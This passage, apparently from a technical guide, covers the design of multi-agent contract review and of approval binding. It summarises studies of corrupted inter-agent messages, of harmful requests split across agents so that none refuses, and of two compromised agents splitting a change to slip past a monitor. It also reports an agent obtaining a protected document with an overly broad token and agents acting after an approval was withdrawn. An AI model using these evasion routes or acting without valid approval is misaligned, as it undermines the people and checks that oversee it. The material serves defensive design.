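Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied this trade-off in organisations where fallible people accept or reject projects. They compared hierarchies, where every level must approve a project, with polyarchies, where any one unit can accept it. Hierarchies accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

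The better rule depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Let q be the share of drafts with a harmful fault, L the loss when the company signs one of them, and B the cost of blocking a sound draft. Unanimity is cheaper than a majority rule if

q × 0.096 × L > (1 − q) × 0.135 × B,

where the two decimals are the differences between the first two rows of the table. If one draft in 100 has such a fault and a false denial costs €50 in staff time, unanimity pays once a bad contract would cost more than about €7,000. If only one in 1,000 has a fault, the threshold is about €70,000, which is more than this amendment is worth. But honest mistakes count as faults too, and the chains in EntCollabBench failed so often without an attacker that one in 100 is probably too low.

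A company can use more than three reviewers. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, also asked how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should need. With five reviewers of the same quality and a rule that four must pass the draft, a planted change gets through 0.7% of the time and a sound draft fails 2.3% of the time. Both rates are lower than with three reviewers who must all pass the draft, but each draft needs two more reviews.

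All these figures assume that every reviewer could notice the change, but the reviewers in the example are specialists. Suppose someone plants a cap on the supplier's liability, and only the legal agent reads liability clauses. The cap then gets through about 18% of the time under unanimity and about 92% under a majority rule. A majority rule makes little sense here because two agents that didn't read the clause can outvote the one that did. The company should keep unanimity and assign a second reader to the most important clauses.

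### Order matters only when reviewers influence each other

The order of the reviewers doesn't affect this calculation. If the workflow tool hides earlier verdicts and comments from later reviewers, sequential review catches the same number of planted changes as parallel review.

That changes once reviewers see each other's verdicts. Suppose each later reviewer copies a pass 70% of the time and otherwise judges for itself. After a pass, it misses the planted change with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, so a unanimous-approval rule lets the change through in 0.2 × 0.76² = 11.6% of cases, about 14 times as often as when reviewers judge independently. Copying also lowers the share of sound drafts that the chain blocks from 14.3% to 7.8%, so a company that tracks only delays would think its reviewers had improved.

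Even a careful reviewer can copy earlier reviewers. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that sensible people can ignore what they know because of what others did before them. Economists call this an information cascade.

Suppose half of all drafts contain a planted change, and each agent flags 80% of those drafts and 5% of sound ones. The security agent finds a problem in a draft but sees that the legal and finance agents, judging independently, have both passed it. A pass is 0.95/0.2 = 4.75 times as likely for a sound draft as for a bad one, so two passes favour a sound draft by about 22.6 to 1. The security agent's own finding favours a bad draft by only 0.8/0.05 = 16 to 1. The draft is therefore more likely to be sound, and an agent trying to be right as often as possible would pass it. It would also pass the draft if it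 had found no problem, so its verdict would give the company no new information.

This is another reason for a reviewing agent to report findings instead of an overall judgment, and not to see what earlier reviewers decided.

### Blind spots that reviewers share

Parallel review stops reviewers from copying each other, but they can still make the same mistake. Suppose all three miss the planted change together in 10% of cases, perhaps because they run on the same model, while each still misses 20% overall. In the remaining cases each reviewer misses 11.1% of changes, so unanimity lets through

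0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ = 10.1%.

Adding reviewers barely helps when they share a blind spot. The five-reviewer rule, which missed 0.7% when errors were independent, also misses 10.1% here. Sah (1991) mentions a well-known theorem that a system of unreliable parts can be made completely reliable, but objects that this takes infinitely many parts and therefore an infinite budget. Even infinitely many reviewers with a shared blind spot would still miss the 10%.

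Shehata and Li's results suggest that different models may miss different problems, so the company could run each reviewer on a different model. A more reliable step is to add another kind of check, such as a program that compares the amendment with the signed contract clause by clause and lists every difference. The program can't judge whether a change is acceptable, but persuasive surrounding text won't cause it to overlook one.

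A company can find out whether its reviewers share blind spots by planting changes in test contracts and counting how many all three miss. In this example, out of 50 planted changes, all three would miss 0.4 on average if they were independent and about five if they shared the blind spot.

### An experiment with 24 orders

The most direct test of review order is a credit-approval experiment by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues in *Position* (May 2026). They generated 5,760 synthetic loan applications, one for every combination of six attributes such as income, credit score and visa status. Four agents with fixed instructions, all running on the same model, judged each application: a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager.

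In the sequential version, each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last agent made the decision. Four agents can take turns in 24 different orders. In the parallel version, each agent read only the application, and a fifth call to the model acted as a judge that turned the four opinions into one decision. The table gives the share of applications that each version approved:

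| Model | Orders tested | Sequential, lowest order | Sequential, highest order | Parallel with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | Not reported |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, which has the full results. The main text gives narrower ranges, 67% to 95% for the smallest model and a spread of 14 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B, and one caption gives the smallest model's maximum as 97.8%. The paper also lists Mistral-7B among its models but reports no results for it. All these models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those a company would use now.

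The same agents, reading the same applications, approved between about a third and almost all of them, depending on which agent went first. They approved the fewest when the risk manager went first and the most when the data scientist did. When the agents worked alone, their approval rates were much closer together. Later risk managers also refused 23% more often when an earlier agent had described a risk as slightly raised but acceptable than when it had described the same data neutrally.

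Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models make these effects worse, but their results are mixed. With the large models, the agents in a chain agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of earlier errors, which does look like a cascade. With the smallest, they agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of earlier errors. However, the gap between the most and least generous orders shrank from 59 percentage points with Llama 3.2 3B to 22 with Llama 3.1 70B.

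The parallel version has no review order to affect the result, but its judge caused a new problem. With Llama 3.2 3B, the review approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others, so it barely distinguished good risks from bad ones. With Llama 3.1 70B, it still distinguished them, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. The small model's result looks more like a weakness of the judge than of the parallel arrangement, since a program that counted verdicts would not lean towards approval when the agents disagreed. Bajaj and colleagues, however, attribute it to the arrangement itself.

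The experiment measured how often the agents approved, not how often they were wrong, and no attacker took part. In the sequential version only the last agent's decision counted, whereas the contract chain needs a pass from all three. The results are therefore good evidence that early opinions can influence later ones, but a company can't use them to estimate how many planted changes its own chain would miss.

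### Why studies of network shape disagree

Other researchers have compared ways of connecting agents. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a star, a central agent hands out the work and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent can contact every other. Their findings differ on which arrangement is safest.

In *MESA*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) corrupted the messages on one connection at a time and counted how often a correct result became wrong. They used five open models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen-3.5-27B. In 20 customer-service tasks, the attack succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh. Each of the five agents held facts that the others lacked, such as the order record or the returns policy, so no agent in a chain could notice that a message was false. When the agents debated a question that all of them could read, the attack's average success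 rate was at most about 7%.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, tested a different threat, a user who asks the system to do something harmful. The same group later ran similar browser tests in Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*. The table shows how often each system completed the harmful task, with the *ORBIT* results in the last row:

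| Harmful requests | Model | Single agent | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 browser tasks | GPT-4o | 10.0% | 16.0% | 31.0% | 7.0% |
| 160 coding tasks | GPT-4o | 9.4% | 42.5% | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| 44 desktop tasks | GPT-4o | 4.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| 100 browser tasks | Qwen3-235B | 17% | Not tested | 36% | 22% |

The star was the worst shape for browser tasks, and the chain was the worst for coding. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to which agents could see the whole request. In the browser star, the central agent split the request into single clicks and form entries, and the agents carrying these out had no reason to refuse. In the mesh, every agent saw the goal and could object. In the coding chain, a design agent turned the request into an ordinary-looking specification before the others saw it. The desktop ranking means little because the difference between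 chain and star is only seven successes against four.

How the agents were arranged mattered much less with stronger models. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the coding tasks, however Hagag and colleagues divided the work between a central agent and its helpers. In *ORBIT*, the rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 0% and 5% in every arrangement. But these models have had a lot of training in refusing harmful requests, which won't necessarily help them notice a false number in another agent's message.

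An attacker's position also matters. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, borrowed a model from the social sciences in which each agent's opinion is a weighted mix of its own starting opinion and its neighbours' opinions. Let N be the number of agents and ψ the weight that honest agents give to others. If an attacker at the centre of a star never changes its mind, its share of the group's average final opinion is

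1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N.

With four agents that give half their weight to others, split equally among their neighbours, the attacker's share is 62.5% at the centre of a star, 43.8% in a mesh and 35% at the edge of a star. In Abedini and colleagues' tests, the model closely matched the behaviour of real language-model agents. If the agents give no weight to others (ψ = 0), the attacker's share is 25% in every position, so the shape of the network doesn't matter. Similarly, the order of reviewers doesn't matter when they can't see each other's verdicts.

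The rankings differ because the studies tested attacks on different things. A mesh helps when agents have overlapping information and can correct a false message, but it also lets a stubborn attacker reach every agent directly. A star is risky if an agent at its centre rewrites the task or pushes its own opinion. In the contract workflow, the centre is the workflow tool, which is ordinary code and does neither. The chains in MESA and in the coding tests were risky because later agents depended on what earlier ones passed on. Reviewers who take turns avoid this dependence if each opens the amendment and the buyer's form in the repository.

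The dependence remains where only one reviewer can see a fact. In the permission table, only the finance agent can read the budget line, so no other reviewer would notice if it reported the budget wrongly. A company should concentrate its extra checks on such facts instead of spreading them evenly. Li and colleagues tested this approach with a detector that compared messages with the receiver's other evidence. When the detector ran on every connection, it prevented 34.0% of attacks and left accuracy on ordinary tasks at 90.9%. When it ran on only the most critical fifth of connections, it prevented 32.2% and left accuracy at 93.3%. For the budget, the best extra check is a program that reads the same budget line.

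### Who may overrule whom

A reviewer who can change a decision may replace a good one with a worse one. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) measured how often this happens. One agent had to rule out any of seven options that failed a fixed requirement, then pick the one with the best overall result from the rest. A reviewer saw the same task and recommended an option. Ali applied two rules to the same recommendations. Under broad override, the reviewer's choice always replaced the original. Under an evidence gate, code allowed the replacement only if the reviewer showed, with figures that matched the task data, that the original broke the requirement and the new option met it.

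The reviewers were Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both small open models. When Ali gave them 96 correct decisions about public policy, each model with broad override replaced 85 of them with worse ones. The evidence gate prevented all of these harmful replacements, and the reviewers still repaired as many decisions that broke the requirement as they did with broad override.

The gate had a larger drawback in a second set of tasks, where the agents chose between groups of public projects. When the original decision met the requirement but wasn't the best option, broad override led to the best one in 51.0% of cases with Qwen and 87.5% with Mistral. The gate blocked all these improvements because no requirement had been broken. The better rule therefore depends on how often the first agent already chooses the best option. Among decisions that met the requirement, the gate did better than broad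 override on these tasks if more than 46% were already the best option with Qwen, or more than 68% with Mistral.

Ali also explicitly told the reviewers that they could keep the decision, replace it or refer it to someone else. Qwen then kept all 48 correct decisions, while Mistral replaced all 48. Neither referred any cases. A company can't assume that a reviewer will keep correct decisions just because its instructions allow it to.

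The permission table lets the amendment's reviewers object but not replace anything. This limits the damage, but the author agent may still spoil a correct clause while trying to satisfy a mistaken objection. Each objection should therefore name the clause and the requirement it breaks. A pass from finance never cancels an objection from legal. If code can confirm an objection, for instance because the price table adds up to more than €40,000, no agent or signer should be able to overrule it. The buyer would have to change the condition first. If an objection rests on judgment, the author agent can correct the draft or dispute the objection, but only a human can overrule it.

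Humans can also overrule objections too readily. Perri (2014), in *Economics of Promotion & Tenure Committees*, found that a second committee can let more weak candidates through if administrators are likely enough to promote people the two committees disagree on. The same can happen with contracts. If two independent reviewers each miss 20% of planted changes, they both miss 4% and disagree on 32%. If the human signs more than half of the faulty drafts they disagree on, more faults get through than with a single reviewer. The company should therefore record each overruled objection and later check who was right.

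### Delay and cost

A chain can stop at the first objection and skip the remaining reviews. With the error rates from the start of this section, a draft with a planted change goes through 1.24 reviews on average, compared with three in parallel. But a sound draft goes through 2.85 reviews in the chain, so if most drafts are sound, the saving is only about 5%. If each review takes ten minutes, a sound draft takes about 29 minutes in the chain and ten minutes in parallel. The extra time matters more when the reviewers are people who each take a day.

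The saving is larger when many drafts have faults. If half do, the chain needs about two reviews per draft, a third fewer than parallel review. But when the chain stops early, the author agent learns of problems one at a time. A draft with both a wrong payment term and a new liability cap may come back from legal for the payment term, then again for the cap. In parallel review, the author agent receives all objections together and can address them in one new version.

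Extra reviews by agents usually take few resources, as they did in Waites's writing system. The larger burden of requiring unanimous approval is that it wrongly returns 14.3% of sound drafts, which a person may have to sort out.

### Edits during review

Both arrangements go wrong if the text changes while reviewers are reading it, but in different ways.

In parallel review, the agents may judge different versions. Suppose all three start on version 3 of the amendment. After five minutes, the legal agent objects and sends it back to draft, and the author agent saves version 4. The finance agent, still reading version 3, then passes it. If the workflow tool records only "finance: passed", it can later combine that pass with a legal verdict on version 4, even though the finance agent never saw the new price table in version 4.

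In a sequential review, earlier reviewers don't see later edits. Suppose the legal agent approves version 3, the finance agent objects to the price, and the author agent corrects it in version 4. If the review resumes with the finance agent, the legal agent doesn't check version 4. An author agent that has followed an instruction in the supplier's attachment could therefore change the liability clause while correcting the price, without the legal agent reviewing the change.

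The solution is to freeze the version under review and count a verdict only for that version. The permission table let every reviewer move the document back to draft at once. In parallel review, the workflow tool should instead hold objections until all three verdicts are in and then move the document itself. Every new version needs new verdicts. (The signer's approval later refers to an exact version in the same way.)

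Reviewers need to see more than the changed sentences, because changes that look harmless separately can cause harm in combination. In *ORBIT*, agents based on GPT-5.4 worked on 50 groups of programming problems while a monitor judged each action separately. The monitor reduced a single compromised agent's success rate from 72% to 12%. When two agents split the harmful change between them, they still succeeded 30% of the time, because each part looked harmless. In the amendment, one edit might narrow the definition of "damage" and a later one might limit the supplier's liability to damage. The legal agent should therefore reread the whole contract, with the differences marked.

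### A mixed design for the amendment

For the €40,000 amendment, the company can combine independent verdicts with a later exchange:

1. **Freeze the version.** The workflow tool locks version 3, so that the author agent can't edit it. Program code checks the total and the payment term and compares the text with the signed contract. If one of these checks fails, the draft goes back before any reviewer reads it.
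2. **Collect independent verdicts.** The three agents start with empty contexts and read version 3 in the repository. The workflow tool hides their verdicts and comments from each other until all three are in. If a verdict doesn't arrive by the deadline, the tool alerts a person and never treats silence as a pass.
3. **Let the reviewers exchange findings.** Each agent then sees the others' findings and the clauses they refer to, but not their verdicts. It may add an objection, but it may not withdraw one.
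4. **Correct and review again.** If there is any objection, the author agent prepares version 4. Code lists every difference from version 3, and all three agents give new verdicts on version 4 before another exchange.
5. **Pass the draft on.** The amendment goes to the human signer once all three agents have passed the same version and no objections remain open.

The exchange of findings is worthwhile because specialists know different things. If the finance agent notices an unexplained discount, the security agent may look for a clause that gives the supplier access to customer data. A compromised reviewer could use the exchange to mislead the others, but it can't turn an objection into a pass because reviewers can only add objections at this stage. It can still cause more false denials, so the chain may need a human more often. The exchange must also respect document labels, so the finance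 agent's confidential price comparison stays out of it.

An agent may repeat the same false objection in every round. If an objection remains after two versions and the author agent still disputes it, the workflow tool should refer it to a person to decide. Nobody appears to have tested this whole design, though each step addresses a weakness described above. The design's advantage over a single reviewer depends on how independent the three agents are.

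### When a plain chain is better

A chain is the better choice when the first check is cheap and rejects many drafts. The mixed design starts with program code to avoid paying for three agents to read an amendment whose price table doesn't add up. A chain is also better if one reviewing agent is much cheaper than the others and catches most of the common mistakes.

Reviews must also run in sequence when one depends on the result of another. For example, if a clause is vague about which systems it covers, the security agent can't assess those systems until the legal agent has identified them. The workflow tool should then pass on the list of systems and the clause, but not the legal agent's verdict.

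Sequential review can also limit who sees confidential data. If the amendment contained personnel data, a chain that stopped at the first objection would show the data to fewer agents than a parallel review would. For routine documents that can wait, such as a notice of the supplier's new postal address, one reviewer followed by a program check is probably enough.

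## Tying an approval to one exact document and action

Suppose all three reviewers have passed version 7 of the €40,000 amendment, and the human signer approves it on Monday evening. By the time the archive agent files the amendment on Tuesday morning, the repository contains a version 8, which differs only in the supplier's bank account. The workflow tool recorded "amendment: approved" without a version number, so the archive agent files the newest version, and the company's next payment goes to an account that nobody approved.

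The permission table should have prevented this edit, since the author agent can change the text only while it is a draft. But an administrator, a folder-synchronising program or someone with a stolen credential may still be able to write to the repository. Binding limits the damage by making an approval valid only for one exact document version and action. Version 8 may appear in the repository, but the workflow tool won't use Monday's approval to file it.

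### The gap between checking and acting

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. The flaw has long been known in operating systems, and Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in agents. They judged that 56 of 66 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark allowed such a change between two tool calls. In chat tasks with GPT-4o, merging the two calls into one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. An edit during so short a gap is much less likely but still possible, and in the contract chain the gap lasts a whole night.

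Several things can go wrong in that gap:

- The content changes, as in version 8.
- The action or the recipient changes. The signer agreed to send the contract to the supplier, and an agent sends it to another address.
- Someone uses the approval twice. An agent repeats a payment request after a network error, and the company pays two times.
- The approval has expired, the signer has withdrawn it, or the reason for it has gone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, give the example of a company that approves an invoice and then blocks the vendor before the payment runs.
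- A linked file changes. Version 7 refers to a price annex, and someone replaces the annex.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists 17 security notices, all with fixes, about released agent products that applied an approval to an action it did not cover.

### The OpenClaw document study

An approval can also fail when the document hasn't changed, if the approval was never specific enough. Shi and Mou (2026) report such a case in *When Approval Becomes Execution*, from a security competition built on the agent software OpenClaw. In a simulated office, one service stored documents and another issued approval tokens, short codes that show an approval exists. The document service refused an agent's first request for a protected document, then released it when the agent presented an ordinary token.

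The token named an approver and a broad type of document, but the document service did not check the combination of requester, approver, approver's authority, approved document, approved action, recipient and purpose. In the contract chain, a service with the same gap might accept an approval to read the amendment as permission to export the price list.

Shi and Mou ran 23 local tests. In all nine runs of the original set-up, the agent obtained and used a token, and in eight it completed the intended operation. In another twelve runs, they removed one part of the attack at a time, and all still succeeded. This suggests that the main weakness was in the service, not in any particular wording of the task. Two runs outside the document service did not show the pattern. The evidence is narrow because it comes from three document tasks in one simulated environment. Shi and Mou recommend tying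 each token to all the missing details, but they did not test this.

### What the approval record contains

An approver's name doesn't show what that person approved. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, gives an example in which Alice approved a $5 refund but the message asks for $50. Its checker therefore accepts an approval only if it comes with the request the approver answered and the exact action they approved.

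For version 7, the approval record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | What code checks before filing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval number | 2291, created for this approval only | No action has used it |
| Request and purpose | Buyer's request 118, to amend the supplier's contract | The filing belongs to the same request |
| Approver | The human signer, by name | This person may sign for €40,000 and did not edit version 7 |
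| Document | Amendment, version 7, digest 5c1e… | The file has the same digest, and no newer version exists |
| Linked files | Price annex and standard terms, joint digest a07b… | The linked files have the same joint digest |
| Action and destination | File in the contract archive | The requested action and destination are the same |
| Conditions | Supplier not blocked, signing rules of 1 October | Both still hold |
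| Valid until | Wednesday, 18:00 | The deadline has not passed |
| Status | Approved, unused | Nobody has withdrawn the approval |

Sending the contract to the supplier is a separate action with its own recipient, so it needs its own record. The signer can create both records with one click if the approval screen shows both actions.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) calls this effect binding and compares it to European payment rules from 2018. Under those rules, the code that authorizes a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. Effect binding extends this link from two fields to every detail of an agent's action.

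A digital signature on the contract file isn't enough, because it doesn't limit where the file goes, how often someone acts on it or how long the approval lasts.

### Computing the digest

The digest is the code that already identifies each version in the handoff record. The workflow tool computes it from the same copy that it shows the signer, and again from the file that is about to go into the archive. If H is the method, commonly SHA-256, the check is

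H(file to be archived) = digest in the approval record.

The comparison will detect the new account number even if an agent described version 8 as a formatting correction. It works only if nobody can find two files with the same digest.

The action needs a digest too, and here a difference in notation can cause trouble. One program may write the amount as 40000 and another as 40000.00, or list the recipient before the amount. The workflow tool therefore first converts the action into a canonical form, with one fixed order and one way of writing each value:

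h = SHA-256(canonical form of the action).

Every program that checks the digest has to use the same form. In a Microsoft toolkit that Kodathala and colleagues tested, three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different digest in a program written in another language. Such a mismatch causes a false denial, not a false approval, and the company can avoid it by storing amounts in whole cents, so that €40,000 is stored as 4,000,000.

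The canonical form must also keep the fields apart. If a program joined the numbers with no separator, contract 11 in version 7 and contract 1 in version 17 would both become 117, and an approval for one would also match the other.

### Comparing and acting in one step

A correct comparison at 9:00 doesn't help if someone saves version 8 at 9:01 and the archive agent files the newest version at 9:02. The workflow tool has to compare and file in a single step that no other program can interrupt. Databases offer this as a transaction, in which either all changes take effect or none do. For the amendment, it would work like this:

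1. The archive agent asks the workflow tool to file the amendment and gives approval number 2291.
2. The tool locks the document, its linked files and the approval record, so that nobody can change them.
3. It computes the digests again and compares every field with the record.
4. If everything matches, it puts that same file in the archive and sets the approval to "used", both in one transaction.
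5. It releases the locks.

If the archive agent presents version 8, the digests don't match, so the tool files nothing and alerts a person. It shouldn't quietly file version 7 instead, because the supplier may really have changed banks. If the change is genuine, version 8 goes through review and signature like any other version.

The workflow tool could use the digest in the record to find the file, so the archive agent would supply only the approval number. ASU, a system Kodathala and colleagues built to test effect binding, similarly stores the approved action outside the agent's reach and later runs the stored copy. If the agent sends different details the second time, ASU rejects the request.

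Marking the approval as "used" prevents a second filing when the first confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again. The tool has to store this mark outside the agent's saved state, because restoring an older copy of that state would otherwise make the approval valid again.

Sending the contract to the supplier is harder, because the company's transaction can't include someone else's server. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a key derived from the approval record to every attempt, so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats. If that system doesn't support such keys and the result of the first attempt is unknown, a person should find out what happened before anyone tries again.

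All routes to the archive need the same check. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for the TYPO3 content-management system, describes two lapses. Only one interface compared the digest of the step a person had reviewed. The software also carried on when it failed to save an approval, so a destructive change could run with no record of who had approved it. In the contract chain, the workflow tool should save the approval record before acting and stop if the save fails.

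#### Tests of effect binding

Kodathala and colleagues ran 27,108 scripted trials in which programs acted as the approver. Changed and repeated actions succeeded every time when an approval covered a whole session instead of one action, whereas ASU stopped them all. They also used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to prove that an approval leads to at most one execution in a model of ASU.

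The proof that the executed action is the one the person approved depends on three assumptions: the person decides from the system's description of the action rather than the agent's, only the real approver can register the signing device, and the approval page shows the same action that the device signs. When Kodathala and colleagues dropped any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Binding an approval to a document therefore doesn't protect a signer who approves version 8 because an agent described it as version 7.

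They also audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and its tools. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure, only three passed fully. None of the runtimes produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. A company may need such a record in a dispute with the supplier. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, describes a signed record of this kind that stays usable outside the system that created it.

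#### Side effects of an approved action

An approved action can also change things that nobody mentioned. In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, the company approves setting an invoice to "paid", and the database automatically adds a notification that nobody approved. Their system, EffectMatch, holds the changes back and lists them. If A is the collection of changes that the company approved and E the collection that the action produced, the changes take effect only if

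E = A.

On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch let all the correct actions through and stopped every incorrect one that Zhang and colleagues tried. For the amendment, it would catch a filing that also updated the supplier's bank details in the payment system. It works best with databases, which can undo a change before it becomes final, whereas it can only report an email after it has been sent.

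### Commit-time authorization

Suppose the signer withdraws approval of version 7 of the contract, and nobody changes the file. The digest still matches, so a tool that checks only the digest would file a contract the company no longer wants. The tool must also check the approval's status, but running the two checks separately can still produce a wrong result.

For example, one signer approves version 7 of a document. Someone then saves version 8 with a new bank account. A second signer approves version 8, notices the new account and withdraws the approval. A program checks for an approval that is still in force and finds the one for version 7. It also checks for an approval of the current version and finds the withdrawn one for version 8. Both checks pass, although no valid approval covers version 8.

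Santos-Grueiro proposed commit-time authorization in July 2026 to rule this out. (The commit is the moment when an action takes effect.) At that moment, a single approval J must meet every condition for action a:

there is a J such that live(J), current(J), ready(J), bound(J, a) and eligible(J).

An approval is live if nobody has withdrawn it, and current if the facts it was based on, such as the version number, have not changed. It is ready if all the required earlier steps are complete. It is bound if it specifies the exact action, target and content requested. It is eligible if nobody has cancelled the part of the workflow requesting the action.

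The tool refuses because the approval of version 7 isn't current and the approval of version 8 isn't live. If a third signer had approved version 8 and not withdrawn that approval, it would be enough. Santos-Grueiro proved these properties in a formal model and used a program to check the proofs. The model assumes that the services report facts honestly, that the policy lists every relevant fact and that every protected action goes through the check.

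#### When approvals and documents are in separate systems

The workflow tool holds the approval and the repository holds the file, so there may be no lock that covers both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The workflow tool checks the approval and issues a permit for this one action, which expires after a time τ. The repository uses up the permit in the same step in which it writes the file. If both systems' clocks are within ε of a common time, the write can happen at most

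τ + 2ε

after the workflow tool issued the permit. A withdrawal during that time comes too late, so τ should be short. In tests with sixteen parallel workers on separate targets, 300 milliseconds was enough for at least 99.69% of the actions in every repetition on cloud machines. The complete exchange typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a contract.

#### Whether agents notice a lost approval

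Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would stop of their own accord. Five models worked on 18 synthetic tasks, under instructions that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agents got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool with which they could look up the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task anyway, without authorization:

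| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider's filter blocked some runs.)

The three stronger models almost always stopped when someone told them about a change, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked for one without being told. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, no notice could have arrived in time, because the agent had sent the final change together with the preparation. A company should tell its agents when a signer withdraws an approval, since this saves wasted work, but the final check has to be in the tool. No unauthorized change took effect when the tool made that check.

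### Files that the approved document depends on

The payment clause in version 7 may refer to the bank account in the supplier's record instead of stating the account details. Anyone who can edit that record can then redirect the money without creating a version 8 or changing the digest of version 7.

In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) measured how often this kind of change happens in software projects, where an approved file typically relies on others. Of 5,251 recorded changes in 20 public repositories, 542 affected at least one file that the approved operation reads. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file itself stayed the same. All the changes were ordinary work, with no attacker involved. The share varied widely between projects, and three of them accounted for 203 of the 296 cases.

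Hossen also showed how an attacker could exploit such a gap. In a copy of one project, a one-line edit to a settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The approved policy file depends on those settings but had not changed, so a check on that file alone passed. A company that stores its approver agent's €25,000 limit in a settings file has the same problem.

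The repair is to compute one digest for the whole set of files. Code sorts the files by their paths p₁, p₂, … and combines each path with the digest of its file f:

D = H(p₁, H(f₁), p₂, H(f₂), …).

If an operation reads everything in a folder, the digest must also cover the list of file names, so that adding a file changes the digest. Hossen calls a binding sound if it covers every file the operation reads, so that no change to them is missed. The binding is exact if it covers no other files, which avoids needless re-approvals.

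#### Who should list the files

Agents are not reliable enough to choose the set of files that an approval covers. Hossen gave four tasks to two coding agents, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents computed the digest correctly in 61 of 62 records and covered every relevant file in 59. But 16 runs of one deployment task produced five different sets of files, and two of those sets left out all 42 files that described what the deployment would create. The two faulty records were well formed and had correct digests, so nothing in them showed that files were missing.

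Hossen recommends that the checking program compute the digest and take the list from a source it can verify, such as one that people have reviewed. For contracts, the company could keep this list with the template. The list might include the price annex, the standard terms and the supplier's payment details. The legal agent can propose additions when a clause refers to something not on the list.

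An even simpler method is to copy the bank account and the price annex into the contract before anyone reviews it. One digest then covers them, and the reviewers and the signer can see everything in one document. Facts that can't go into the contract, such as whether the supplier is blocked, should be listed as conditions in the approval record.

### When harmless edits void an approval

Changing a document changes its digest, whether the edit replaces a bank account or corrects a comma. If someone fixes a typo in version 7 after the signer has approved it, the approval no longer matches the document, and the signer has to approve it again.

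How often an approval must be renewed depends on how much it covers. At the average rates in Hossen's sample, 100 changes to a repository would void an approval about 5 times if it covered only the approved file, about 10 times if it covered all the files that the operation reads, and 100 times if it covered the whole repository. The first figure is low only because the approval would have stayed valid after five or six changes that affected the operation. A company that ties approval of the amendment to the entire contract folder would have to ask the signer again whenever someone adds an unrelated letter.

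Santos-Grueiro's tests show the same problem on a smaller scale. One policy tied each approval to the whole record, so the check refused 16 changes because someone had edited a field that the agents hadn't read. All five models also sent two approved changes to the same record at once, and the first change raised the version number, which voided the approval for the second. In another test, checking only the facts that mattered for each action let through nine harmless cases that a version counter for the whole service had blocked.

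For a contract, the company can't safely limit the check to certain clauses, because a change to a definition can alter the meaning of other clauses. It can instead finish the layout and export the final file before the review starts. The workflow tool can also file the contract as soon as the signer approves it, which leaves less time for edits.

#### Approving only the change

If a correction is still necessary, the signer may not have to reread the whole contract. Bindschaedler and colleagues record an approval with edits as separate digests of the old version, the change and the new version. Code applies the change to the old version and confirms that the result is the new one. The signer could then approve a corrected date by reading only that correction, with proof that nothing else had changed. The reviewing agents should still read the new version in full, as after any other correction.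 On amendments of up to €25,000, the approver agent can simply judge the whole text again.

#### Reusing earlier approvals

Bindschaedler and colleagues also examined whether a system could reuse an earlier approval when the same material came up again under the same policy. Each reuse would create a new record that points to the original decision. In a replay of 271,035 past decisions from public data, reuse would have avoided 0.9% of the reviews of code changes written by agents and 16.8% of the reviews of machine translations. For the translations, about a third of the reused approvals differed from what the human had decided in the later case.

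A looser rule that skipped review for short, supposedly low-risk translations saved another 8.2%, but about 63% of those decisions differed from the human's. A different decision isn't necessarily better, and these rates are too high for contracts. Amendments are rarely identical, so exact reuse would probably save as little as it did for code.

#### Limited standing permissions

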